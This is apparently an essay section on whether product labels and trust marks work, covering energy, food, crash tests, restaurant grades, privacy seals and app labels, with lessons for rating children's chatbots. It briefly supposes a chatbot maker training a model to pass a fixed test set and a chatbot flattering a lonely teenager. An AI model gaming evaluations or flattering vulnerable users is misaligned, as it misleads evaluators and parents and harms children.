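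In *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?*, Allcott and Knittel (2019) gave fuel-economy information to new-car shoppers in two experiments and found no effect on the average fuel economy of the cars the shoppers bought. They concluded that American fuel-economy standards are much stricter than the kinds of ignorance and inattention they tested could justify. They disclose that the Ford-MIT Alliance funded the work, and a carmaker has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, the finding agrees with the one from the call centre.

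Energy labels may still be useful despite the results of these two studies. New cars in America already had to display their fuel economy, so the car experiments measured the effect of adding information, not of removing the existing label. Labels could also improve people's choices without changing the average. In Davis and Metcalf's experiment, the average hardly changed, but the efficient air conditioners went to the people who needed them most.

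There is some evidence that this matching is poor in practice. Davis and Metcalf looked at real purchases and found that people in places with high running costs were no more likely than people elsewhere to invest in efficient appliances, and perhaps less likely. The yellow label shows a national figure, which gives people in those places no particular reason to choose a more efficient model.

### Why some buyers rely on the star alone

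To work out what a refrigerator will cost to run, a buyer has to find the local price of electricity (3 to 42 cents per kilowatt-hour in Houde's data for 2008), guess how long the refrigerator will last, and add up the bills. Checking for an Energy Star label takes a second. Houde suggests that people weigh the effort against the likely benefit, so some do the sums, some look for the label, and others ignore energy altogether.

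He couldn't observe what anyone read in the shop, so he used the pattern of sales to estimate how common each of the three kinds of buyer was. Buyers who calculate running costs should respond to local electricity prices and ignore the star, while those who look for the star should respond when a model gains or loses it.

| Household income | Consider running costs | Rely on the star | Ignore energy | Extra that star-reliant buyers would pay |
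|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000–$99,999 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The averages are modest because most people would pay nothing for the star, while a minority would pay a great deal (last column). Those sums are on top of the small value of the electricity saved. In 2008 the average refrigerator with a star used 68 kilowatt-hours a year less than the average one without. At the average electricity price, this was worth about $8 a year, or less than $140 over 18 years.

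These buyers may have enjoyed doing something for the environment, or they may have assumed that a refrigerator with a star was better made in general. Houde can't tell which. The difference matters a great deal, because a buyer who wanted to help the environment got roughly what she paid for, while one who expected a more reliable compressor misunderstood the mark.

The star may even discourage people from looking at better information. In Houde's model, some buyers would read the running costs if there were no star. When he simulated a market without it, buyers were slightly better off, by about $5 per refrigerator in the two lower income groups and $12 in the highest. Most of this gain comes from treating the large sums people pay for the star as mistakes. It shrinks to between $1 and $3 if buyers value the star only for the average saving. The simulation also keeps the refrigerators and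 their prices the same, although manufacturers design products with the star in mind.

Newell and Siikamäki's results are more favorable to the star. When it was the only information on the label, people were willing to pay $667 more for a heater that had it. Such a heater saved an average of $109 a year, which was worth $733 over its lifetime after discounting future savings to reflect people's impatience. The star was therefore a fairly good guide for people who wouldn't calculate the savings themselves.

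Parents choosing a chatbot have even more reason than appliance buyers to rely on a simple mark, since a full set of test results would take much longer to read than a yellow energy label. Whoever awards the mark would therefore have to make sure it means roughly what parents think it means.

### The petrol-powered alarm clock

People who rely on a mark also rely on somebody having checked the product. In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested whether Energy Star checked products before certifying them. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how the investigators invented four manufacturers, gave them websites, mobile phones and rented mailboxes, and applied for certification for 20 products that didn't exist.

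Energy Star approved 15 of the 20 products, rejected two and hadn't answered about the other three by the end of the investigation. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Another approved product was described as a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Its efficiency figures were plausible, and officials admitted that probably nobody had read the rest of the form. The website for a third approved product, an air cleaner, showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it.

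Energy Star officials noticed that one dehumidifier's claimed efficiency was 20% higher than that of any approved rival. They emailed the fictitious company to ask whether the figure was correct, and approved the product after the company said it was.

Outside checks worked when officials followed them up. A ventilating fan did not qualify because the independent testing body named on its form had never tested it, and a light bulb did not qualify because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. The air cleaner was also supposed to meet an outside laboratory's safety standard, but the investigators left the file number blank and officials accepted their emailed confirmation that it complied.

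GAO didn't test what happened after products went on sale. Energy Star officials said they tested some popular products bought from shops and manufacturers reported one another's false claims. Complaints from competitors had indeed led the Department of Energy, which helped run the programme, to question how LG tested some of its refrigerators. The department later ordered LG to remove the star from several models. But competitors can complain only once a product exists, and by then somebody may already have bought it.

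The EPA had planned to introduce independent testing for most kinds of product before GAO published its findings, but the embarrassment seems to have made it move faster. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes how the programme began revising its standards and certification process after the report. Since 2011, manufacturers have had to test products in an EPA-recognised laboratory and have an outside body certify the results. These bodies also retest a sample of certified models each year. The star had therefore been in use for almost two decades before it became a true certification mark for most products.

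### Why energy is an easy case

Even at its worst, Energy Star had a single quantity to check, electricity use, which has an agreed unit. Two competent laboratories that follow the same procedure should get nearly the same result for the same refrigerator, though companies and regulators may still argue about the procedure, as LG and the Department of Energy did in court. Chatbots have no comparable unit for combining good help with algebra and a bad reply about self-harm into one score.

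A refrigerator also changes little after it is tested. Houde chose refrigerators partly because their owners' habits have little effect on how much electricity they use. Air conditioners are harder to label, since a household in Florida can expect to run one for nearly nine times as many hours as a household in Maine. Davis and Metcalf could correct for this using local hours of use and electricity prices. Nobody has a similar formula for predicting, from a chatbot's average behaviour, how it is likely to behave with one lonely 14-year-old.

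Buyers who pay the electricity bill also have a selfish reason to care about the label. That incentive is weaker when someone else pays. Landlords often choose the appliances while tenants pay for the power, and Newell and Siikamäki cite a study that found renters were 1 to 10 percentage points less likely than owner-occupiers to have Energy Star appliances. Similarly, a parent may choose a chatbot that a child uses, although parents presumably care far more about their children than landlords do about tenants' bills.

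Researchers can also use energy bills to judge whether a label has helped. Even if they disagree about the discount rate, they can add an appliance's price to its running costs and see whether people who saw the label spent less in total. But parents disagree about what makes a chatbot a good choice. Some would accept a higher risk of an unsuitable reply in exchange for better homework help, and others wouldn't, so an experiment could show that a rating changed parents' choices without showing that it improved them.

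## Do labels change what companies make?

A label that few shoppers read could still do a lot of good if it leads manufacturers to improve their products. If a baker uses less salt to avoid a bad grade, everyone who buys the bread eats less salt, even if they never look at the label. Encouraging companies to change their recipes is a key aim of food labels, according to *What is the Likely Impact of the Proposed Food and Drug Administration Front-of-Package Criteria* (2026), and some supporters think it matters more than anything shoppers do. But a company can also raise its score without changing the product much.

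### Food: shoppers and recipes

In 2016 the French government asked researchers to find out which of four nutrition labels competing for its approval worked best in real shops. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. Research assistants put 1.9 million stickers on bread, pastries and ready meals in 40 supermarkets, with ten supermarkets per label, and left 20 others unlabelled for comparison. Loyalty cards recorded what people bought during the ten-week trial.

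The most successful label was Nutri-Score, which grades food from A to E. Purchases of the healthiest third of products rose by 14%, but people bought about as much of everything else as before. The nutritional quality of the labelled food they bought improved by only 2.5%, which could have been due to chance. The same four labels had effects 17 times as large, on average, in a laboratory experiment by Crosetto and colleagues, in which people chose from a paper catalogue knowing they would have to buy some of what they picked.

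The shoppers had understood Nutri-Score well. When interviewers in the shops asked people to rank three products by nutritional quality, 89% got it right with the label, compared with 56% in the same shops before the trial. About half had noticed the labels on the shelves, but shoppers didn't act on them much. Dubois and colleagues suggest that people in the laboratory paid more attention because they knew researchers were watching and had seen the same catalogue without labels minutes earlier.

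Officials who rely on laboratory results could therefore expect far too much from labels. Egnell and colleagues used Crosetto's results to estimate that Nutri-Score could prevent about 7,680 deaths in France. Dubois and colleagues recommend redoing that calculation with their own much smaller figures, though they add that even small improvements in diet can matter for health.

The French trial did not examine recipes, and ten weeks of stickers would have given manufacturers little reason to change them. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019), which combined 60 studies from 11 countries, is more useful here. According to the World Obesity Federation's summary, labelling led people to eat less fat and more vegetables but did not significantly change their sodium intake. Manufacturers nevertheless reduced the sodium in their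 products, along with artificial trans fat.

The trans fat result is less certain. *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children and Adolescents?* reports that American companies removed a great deal of trans fat after they had to start declaring it on packets in January 2006. But a later review, *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, found reductions only with labels that endorse healthier products. All the bad publicity about trans fat in those years must have worried manufacturers too.

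Chile offers the clearest case of a label changing recipes. Since 2016 it has required a warning on the front of any packaged food with more than a set concentration of sugar or calories. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) found that breakfast cereal shoppers switched from products with warnings to products without them, mostly giving up cereals they had wrongly believed to be healthy. Manufacturers changed many recipes, and a lot of products ended up just under the limits. The paper estimates that the labels made consumers better off by the equivalent of 1.8% of their spending, and that the companies' responses increased the benefit.

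A second study, Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle's *Food Labeling Policies*, looked at many kinds of food and found that Chileans' sugar intake fell by 9% and calorie intake by 6%. Recipes changed much more in some categories than in others, apparently because some recipes are cheaper to change.

So food labels do change products, but shoppers matter too. Shoppers in Chile responded to the labels, especially when a warning contained information that was new to them, and companies presumably found new recipes worth the expense because they feared losing customers.

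### The passenger's side of the car

Crash tests, the model for Common Sense Media's chatbot ratings, have changed how companies build cars. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American insurers, introduced a test that simulates a car clipping a tree or an oncoming vehicle. Only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. The impact misses most of the structure that protects people in a head-on crash.

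At first most models earned poor or marginal crash ratings, the two lowest. Manufacturers strengthened the passenger compartment, lengthened the side airbags and in some cases extended the bumper. Two thirds of 2017 models earned a good rating, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017).

But the IIHS had noticed that some cars had extra structures only on the left. Its spokesman Russ Rader said in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* that it saw this "frequently enough" to try moving the barrier to the other side. It tested seven small SUVs that all had top ratings for protecting the driver. Gardner Business Media's *IIHS May Add "Small Overlap" Crash Test for Passenger Side* reports that only one, the Hyundai Tucson, protected the passenger as well.

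IIHS's *Small overlap gap* describes some of the others. The passenger door of the Toyota RAV4 opened, so a passenger might have been thrown out in a real crash. The pillar holding the Nissan Rogue's door hinges tore off completely. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides but crumpled further into the passenger's space than into the driver's. The IIHS thinks the manufacturers probably used a different material, or metal a few millimetres thicker, on the driver's side only, a difference no buyer could have seen in a showroom.

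Drivers were safer, and the IIHS had itself started by testing the driver's side because every car has a driver and many trips have no passenger, so it would be harsh to call this cheating. But a couple who chose a car for its good rating would naturally have assumed that the rating covered both of them.

The IIHS published these results in 2016 and began rating the passenger side in 2017. Ten of the first 13 mid-size cars it rated were good, according to *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) suggests that the published research had given the industry advance warning. Because the earlier results were for SUVs, comparing them with the mid-size cars' ratings can't show how much any one model improved. The IIHS later refused its top award to any car that didn't protect both sides equally, according to Gardner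 Business Media's *IIHS Toughens Small-Overlap Barrier Crash Test*.

### Just good enough for the star

A manufacturer can also improve a product only as far as the label requires. Under the 2008 rules, a refrigerator that used 30% less electricity than the legal maximum got the same Energy Star as one that used 20% less, the minimum for certification. Houde (2018), in *Bunching with the Stars*, found that refrigerator models clustered at the requirement. The certified models also cost more, and the difference matched the extra amount the average buyer would pay for certification. Manufacturers and shops therefore seem to have kept much of the value that buyers placed on the star.

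These refrigerators did use less electricity, so their makers weren't gaming the test. But the requirement can either raise or lower efficiency. A company planning a model that saves 17% has a good reason to aim for 20%, while one that could have reached 25% may stop at 20%. In a companion paper, *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* (2018), Houde warns that a pass-fail mark may crowd out high quality.

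Chile's warnings have a similar weakness. A cereal far above the sugar limit carries the same warning as one slightly above it, so its maker gains nothing from a modest reduction. A graded scale such as Nutri-Score gives companies more chances to earn a better label with a small improvement. A single pass mark for chatbots would have to be high enough to be worth reaching but low enough that companies with bad products didn't give up.

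### Fuel savings that existed only in the laboratory

Much of the improvement in European cars was not real. Official ratings of their fuel consumption and carbon emissions come from a laboratory test. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) studied the gap between those ratings and performance on the road. For 2014 models, the gap averaged more than 50%, according to their summary for the Cato Institute. At that rate, a car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would have used more than 7.5 on the road.

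The gap had grown as governments came to rely on the ratings for climate policy. The two economists calculate that about 65% of the apparent gains in fuel economy since the policy began were false. They see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it.

Tuning a car for the test costs less than building a more efficient engine, and carmakers pass some of the saving on in lower prices. So in most of the economists' simulations, buyers ended up better off overall, even if the rating had fooled them. The cost fell on everyone affected by the extra carbon emissions, a total of about $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014.

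That reasoning gives little reassurance to a parent choosing a chatbot. A lower price can make up for a car's higher petrol bill but not for harm to a child, and many chatbots are free anyway.

### Cleaner kitchens or kinder inspectors?

For years, the letter grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows were the most celebrated example of a label improving what businesses sell. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera film of filthy kitchens, and two months later Los Angeles County introduced the grades. Inspectors start from 100 points and deduct, for example, five for food at the wrong temperature, three for evidence of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet. A restaurant needs 90 points for an A and 80 for a B.

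*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores before and after the change. The average rose from about 75 to about 90, but the county had also revised its scoring rules twice, which accounted for roughly ten points. Jin and Leslie attributed 4.4 points to the compulsory display of grades.

Restaurant owners had a financial reason to care about their grades. Before the grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in 5.7% more than before, those with a B gained 0.7%, and those with a C lost 1%.

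Higher scores could have meant that kitchens were cleaner, or that inspectors had become more lenient because they knew a B now cost the owner money. Jin and Leslie therefore looked for evidence that didn't come from inspectors, and found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California.

After this finding, nearly 30 places around the world introduced restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates identified by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. These researchers had believed the finding themselves during three years of work on food safety, before they collected many more years of data.

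In the mid-1990s, southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, mainly because of contaminated eggs from one large ranch. By the time Los Angeles introduced its grades, cases had been falling for several years. In 1998 they fell by 20% in Los Angeles, but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, as if they too had introduced grades in 1998, and got an "effect" of about the same size. When they corrected the method and used a better comparison, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

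In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie accepted that Los Angeles had not done significantly better than the rest of southern California, but suggested that its grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible. Inspectors needed months to grade more than 20,000 restaurants, yet the benefit would have had to appear at once, and equally, across 55,000 square miles. The outbreak is a much better explanation.

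Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and nobody has overturned them. Restaurants may well have become cleaner, but without the fall in illness as evidence, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from more generous marking. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York, which gives some reason to doubt these scores too.

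Evidence from New York City and San Francisco is more encouraging. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports a fall in illness after the city began posting grades in 2010, though, as with Los Angeles, any such study needs to be checked for other changes affecting salmonella at the time. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the review site Yelp to show an alert on the pages of restaurants with poor hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that customers became less interested in those restaurants and that the restaurants became less likely to get a second alert. Here too, though, the measure of success was the inspectors' own score.

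### When a better score means a better product

For labels to change what companies make, companies have to lose something by getting a bad label or having none. In the French supermarkets, labels were voluntary and shoppers did not avoid products without them, so a company with unhealthy food could simply decline to take part. According to the review of front-of-pack labels, compulsory labels are likely to change recipes more than voluntary ones, but the review found only eight studies of compulsory schemes, from three countries, and could not compare the two types directly.

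Mandatory labels don't guarantee that companies will change their products, either. New York City required chain restaurants to put a warning symbol beside very salty dishes, but *Changes in consumer purchasing patterns at New York City chain restaurants* notes that the restaurants offered just as many of these dishes about a year later. A year may have been too short, or customers may not have cared enough.

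If companies want a better score, a label's effect depends largely on whether they can get one without improving the product. A Chilean cereal maker has to cut sugar to remove its sugar warning, because the label depends on what is in the packet. A crash test measures real protection, but only for one kind of crash on one side of the car. The European fuel test gave carmakers so much leeway that raising the score was often cheaper than saving fuel. A chatbot test with a fixed list of questions would probably be more like the crash test or the fuel test than the sugar limit, since a company could train its model to answer those questions well and leave its other replies unchanged.

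It also helps if someone checks the result by other means. Reynaert and Sallee could compare the laboratory figures with fuel use on the road. When the IIHS moved its crash-test barrier to the other side of the car, manufacturers' scores fell sharply and some doors failed. An organisation that rates chatbots would similarly need to keep some tests secret and change them often, even though this would make it harder for parents to compare ratings from year to year.

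## Do trust marks show people whom to trust?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) chooses which cars to crash-test and publishes the results whether or not the makers like them. With a trust mark, the company usually applies, pays a fee and shows the mark to customers if it passes. How reliably the mark identifies trustworthy companies therefore depends on which companies apply as well as on how carefully the certifier checks them. The best-known privacy seal of the early web was more common on untrustworthy sites than on trustworthy ones.

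### Who buys a seal?

In a hypothetical market of 100 online shops, 80 are honest and 20 cheat. Shoppers can't tell them apart, so a seal brings any shop 1,000 extra customers a year. An honest shop makes $4 from each of these customers. A dishonest one makes $10, because it also sells their email addresses and sends them shoddy goods. The seal is therefore worth $4,000 a year to an honest shop and $10,000 to a dishonest one. The table shows what each type of shop gains after paying the certifier, assuming that applicants pay even if they fail.

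| Certifier's check | Fee | Honest shop | Dishonest shop (on average) | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000 | +$1,000 | +$7,000 | Everyone |
| None | $5,000 | –$1,000 | +$5,000 | Only dishonest shops |
| Catches four cheats in five | $3,000 | +$1,000 | –$1,000 | Only honest shops |

In the first case, 20% of the shops with a seal are dishonest, the same as among shops in general, so the seal is useless to shoppers. In the second, every shop with a seal is dishonest, so the seal is worse than useless. Economists call it adverse selection when less trustworthy sellers are more eager to get the mark. In the third case, the check isn't perfect, but it's good enough that a dishonest shop would expect to lose by applying.

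In real markets, an honest shop's new customers may come back for years, which makes a seal more valuable to it than in this example, while a famous shop hardly needs one. However much a seal is worth to a shop, it is evidence of honesty only if honest shops are more likely to have it than dishonest ones.

### TRUSTe's seal

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) applied that test to real websites. TRUSTe, a San Francisco organisation, charged up to $7,999 a year for a seal about a website's privacy practices. Microsoft and eBay displayed it.

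Edelman, an economist at Harvard, judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's computers automatically visited websites, gave each sign-up form a fresh email address, and counted the junk mail that arrived. They also installed the programs they found and checked them for spyware. Edelman then compared the results for about half a million popular sites with TRUSTe's list of members.

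Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. Most certified sites were fine, but shoppers should have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail tests of trustworthiness.

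One certified company made advertising software that could install itself without consent and came back disguised as a printer driver if the user removed it. Another promised free gifts, and a tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week.

TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it, and its rules did not restrict spyware or the amount of email a site could send. That helps to explain the result, but it is also the best objection to the study, since SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had never promised to check. Edelman replies that ordinary users took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. That would be a natural misunderstanding, and people could make the same mistake about a chatbot if its company held a certificate for how it manages its work.

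TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims may be true, but a certifier can turn away 12% of applicants and still end up with worse members than average if enough bad companies apply.

Adverse selection seems to have grown over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. (This is lower than 5.4% because it covers all members, including less popular sites.) Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is only approximate. He argues that the seal earned its reputation from the respectable companies that founded it, and that less respectable ones could then profit from that reputation until shoppers noticed the change. Shoppers may have been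 slow to notice. He cites a study of price-comparison sites in which shops with seals could charge more without losing customers.

BBBOnLine, a stricter seal run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 members in the sample were untrustworthy. That is too few sites to prove much, and when Edelman looked only at the more complex sites, his estimate for BBBOnLine turned negative, though this too could have been chance. The checks also slowed the programme, which had a backlog, had issued just 631 certificates, and eventually stopped accepting new applicants.

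In a complaint announced in November 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recertify every company annually but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also accused TRUSTe of letting members describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its checks. "Seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers," the FTC commented, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). If that is right, a seal without checks can harm the consumers who rely on it.

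### Certificates for children's apps

TRUSTe also certified services for children. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), American websites and apps aimed at under-13s generally need a parent's consent before they collect a child's personal information. The FTC enforces the law and approves private certification programmes, known as safe harbors. Each programme must review its members at least once a year and discipline those that break its rules. A company that follows an approved programme's guidelines counts as complying with the law.

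This gives companies a reason to join even if no parent ever notices the seal. kidSAFE, one of the certifiers, advertises that certification helps "shield them from the threat of FTC fines and enforcement". The FTC can still take action against a member that breaks the rules, but it will consider the company's record in the programme.

In 2018 computer scientists published tests of 5,855 free Android apps for children. Their software opened each app, pressed buttons more or less at random, and recorded what information the app sent and to whom. The researchers also wanted to know whether certified apps behaved better. Only two of the seven certifiers published lists of the apps they had certified, so the researchers searched for seals and for mentions in privacy policies, and found 237 certified apps.

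Of these, 24 sent out a child's location or contact details without a parent's consent. That is 10%, about double the rate for all the children's apps. But the certifiers differed enormously:

| Certifier | Certified apps tested | Sent location or contact details |
|---|---|---|
| Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) | 66 | 1 |
| PRIVO | 57 | 7 |
| ESRB | 43 | 1 |
| kidSAFE | 42 | 4 |
| TRUSTe | 24 | 10 |
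| iKeepSafe and Aristotle | 5 | 1 |

Without TRUSTe's apps, the rate falls to 6.6%. The apps certified by CARU and by ESRB, the games rating board, did better than children's apps overall, although the numbers are small. Yet the FTC had given all seven certifiers the same approval, so parents had no easy way to know which seals to trust.

These were potential violations, since the law has exceptions that a computer can't always recognise. But software that presses buttons at random will miss anything behind a login screen, so the apps may have sent out more than the researchers saw.

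New York's attorney general had already found something similar. He investigated Roblox and Hasbro, which had both used TRUSTe's programme, and found that third-party trackers on their websites broke the children's privacy law, according to the IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program*. According to the law firm Hunton (2017), he alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan the children's pages of "most or all" of 32 customers for such trackers. TRUSTe paid $100,000 to settle the case.

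The FTC took much longer to act against a certifier. In 2021 it warned Aristotle, which it had approved in 2012, that the company might not be monitoring its members properly. Aristotle's answer was inadequate, and FTC staff said they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle then withdrew, and in August the FTC announced it had removed the company from its list of approved certifiers. This was the first removal in the two decades since the children's privacy rule took effect.

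In 2025 the FTC changed its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* to require certifiers to publish a list of every company and service they have certified and update it every six months. Researchers who test certified apps will therefore no longer have to search for seals. Certifiers must also send the agency copies of complaints about their members every year and explain how they decide whom to discipline. From 2028 they must report every three years on the technology they use for their checks. Edelman had suggested in 2009 that regulators should collect complaints about certified sites.

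Some certifiers welcomed the changes. PRIVO said it had called for more transparency for years and that weak programmes undermine the whole system. BBB National Programs' *Foghorn Whistle Blows* expresses confidence that the new rules will help parents and businesses understand the value of safe harbors. CARU, which BBB National Programs runs, has more reason for confidence than most, given its results in the 2018 tests. But the new rules mostly give the FTC more documents to review. Parents can now check whether an app is certified, but they still can't see how it did in its annual review.

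### Who pays the certifier?

When the FTC removed Aristotle, Samuel Levine, the FTC's consumer-protection chief, said there was "a clear conflict of interest" in letting companies fund the organisations that police them. A certifier earns a fee for each company it approves. If it becomes stricter, some members will leave and may join a rival. In the ten years to 2006, TRUSTe revoked only two certificates. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

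The fee can't be the whole explanation, because ESRB and CARU also depended on industry money and the apps they certified did much better. A certifier that expects to be in business for decades has some reason to protect its reputation, and ESRB also risked discrediting its rating system. But this incentive is weak if outsiders can't see which certifiers are careless, as was true of the children's programmes until researchers tested the apps.

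The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to payment.

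A certifier can also get its money from someone who is harmed by its mistakes. Car insurers, for instance, fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), and they have to pay when people are hurt in crashes. It's harder to think of an equivalent for chatbots, unless insurers start to cover chatbot makers against lawsuits on a large scale.

### Why eBay's badges worked

Since 2009 eBay has given a Top Rated badge to sellers who make enough sales, have few disputes and get good ratings from buyers. The company uses its own records to decide who qualifies, and takes the badge away if a seller's performance declines.

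The badge is more useful than the ordinary feedback score beside each seller's name. Buyers are reluctant to leave bad reviews, and Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015) that the median seller's feedback was 100% positive, so the score does little to help buyers tell sellers apart.

In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (2015), Daniel Elfenbein, Raymond Fisman and Brian McManus compared near-identical listings on eBay's British site with and without the "top rated seller" badge. The badge increased demand, especially in categories where few other sellers had one and for sellers who had not been trading long. So buyers responded more when it gave them information they couldn't easily get another way.

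Adverse selection is much less of a problem with eBay's badge because a dishonest seller would have to treat hundreds of customers well to get it. That costs them far more than it costs an honest seller, who would have treated those customers well anyway, whereas both paid the same fee for TRUSTe's seal. eBay also has a direct interest in giving the badge to the right sellers, because it takes a commission on sales and will lose business if buyers stop trusting the site.

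eBay also relies on its buyers, who know whether the parcel came and whether the camera in it worked, and thousands of them report back. Chatbot users are often worse judges of what they have received. A lonely teenager might give top marks to a chatbot that flatters him and tells him his friends don't understand him. A company that rates chatbots could use records of real conversations, as eBay uses records of real sales, but it couldn't simply add up users' star ratings.

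### The mark nobody missed

An accurate mark can't help people who don't notice it. For years, web browsers showed the legal name of certain companies in the address bar, often in green, beside the padlock. To get this, a company had to buy an "extended validation" certificate from a certificate authority, which checked that the company existed and controlled the website. The name was meant to show a bank's customers, for example, that they weren't on a fake site.

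Christopher Thompson and colleagues at Google tested whether this worked in *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019). In a very large experiment, they hid the company name from some real Chrome users and compared their behaviour with that of users who could still see it. If users relied on the name, some of those who couldn't see it should have hesitated on login and payment pages. On most measures, the two groups behaved the same. Google moved the name out of the address bar later that year.

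Some careful people may have used the name, but too few to affect the totals. The result is still unsurprising, because a fake banking site didn't have to forge the mark and could just leave the space empty. The mark could protect only customers who knew it should be there and noticed it was missing. A voluntary mark for safe chatbots would have the same weakness, since a child who downloads an unmarked companion app would see nothing to worry about.

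Even people who looked at the name could be misled. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc., the name of a well-known payments firm in California, and got a valid certificate for it. The authority had made no mistake, because he did own a company with that name. A mark can therefore be accurate without showing people whether they are dealing with the company they have in mind.

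### Privacy labels in the app store

Chatbot apps in Apple's store already carry a privacy label as well as an age rating. Apple has required developers to fill one in for every new or updated app since December 2020. The label lists the kinds of data the app collects, such as location or contacts, and shows whether the developer links them to the user. Developers supply this information themselves.

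Many app privacy labels are wrong. Simon Koch and colleagues, in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), opened 1,687 apps from the German store and recorded the data they sent before anyone used them. At least 276, or 16%, sent data that their labels didn't mention. The true share is probably higher, because many apps collect most of their data once somebody starts using them. Some developers may have lied, but others probably didn't know what the third-party advertising and analytics code in their apps was doing.

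The labels do seem to have affected downloads. In *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (2021), Bo Bian, Xinchen Ma and Huan Tang compared iPhone apps with the Android versions of the same apps, which had no such label at the time. They report that weekly downloads of the average iPhone app fell by 14%, relative to the Android version, after its label appeared. The fall was greater for apps that collected more data and for those with close substitutes. This effect is surprisingly large compared with those found for energy and food labels. Apple was also tightening its rules on tracking in this period, so the labels may not account for the whole fall.

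If the effect is real, the inaccuracy is more serious, because a developer who admits to collecting a lot of data loses customers to one who collects as much but doesn't say so. As in the example of the shops, somebody has to check the labels, or they will benefit developers who don't disclose what they collect.

### Security labels for connected devices

Singapore's label for internet-connected devices, such as cameras and smart locks, has four levels to limit the cost of checking. The government's Cyber Security Agency launched it in 2020. For the first two levels, the maker declares that the device meets certain requirements, such as having no universal default password, and supplies evidence. For the third and fourth, an approved laboratory tests the device, and at the fourth its staff try to break in. Wi-Fi routers sold in Singapore must reach at least the first level, but the label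 is voluntary for most other devices.

The scheme lets a small company start with a cheap label and gives others a reason to pay for proper tests. But it puts self-declared ratings and independent assessments on the same scale, so a shopper who sees a rating of two out of four may not realise that no laboratory has tested the device.

Some evidence suggests that people would like such labels. Shane Johnson and colleagues, in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (2020), asked British consumers to choose between imaginary devices. People preferred devices with a security label and would pay more for them. But, as with food labels, the effect in real shops could be much smaller.

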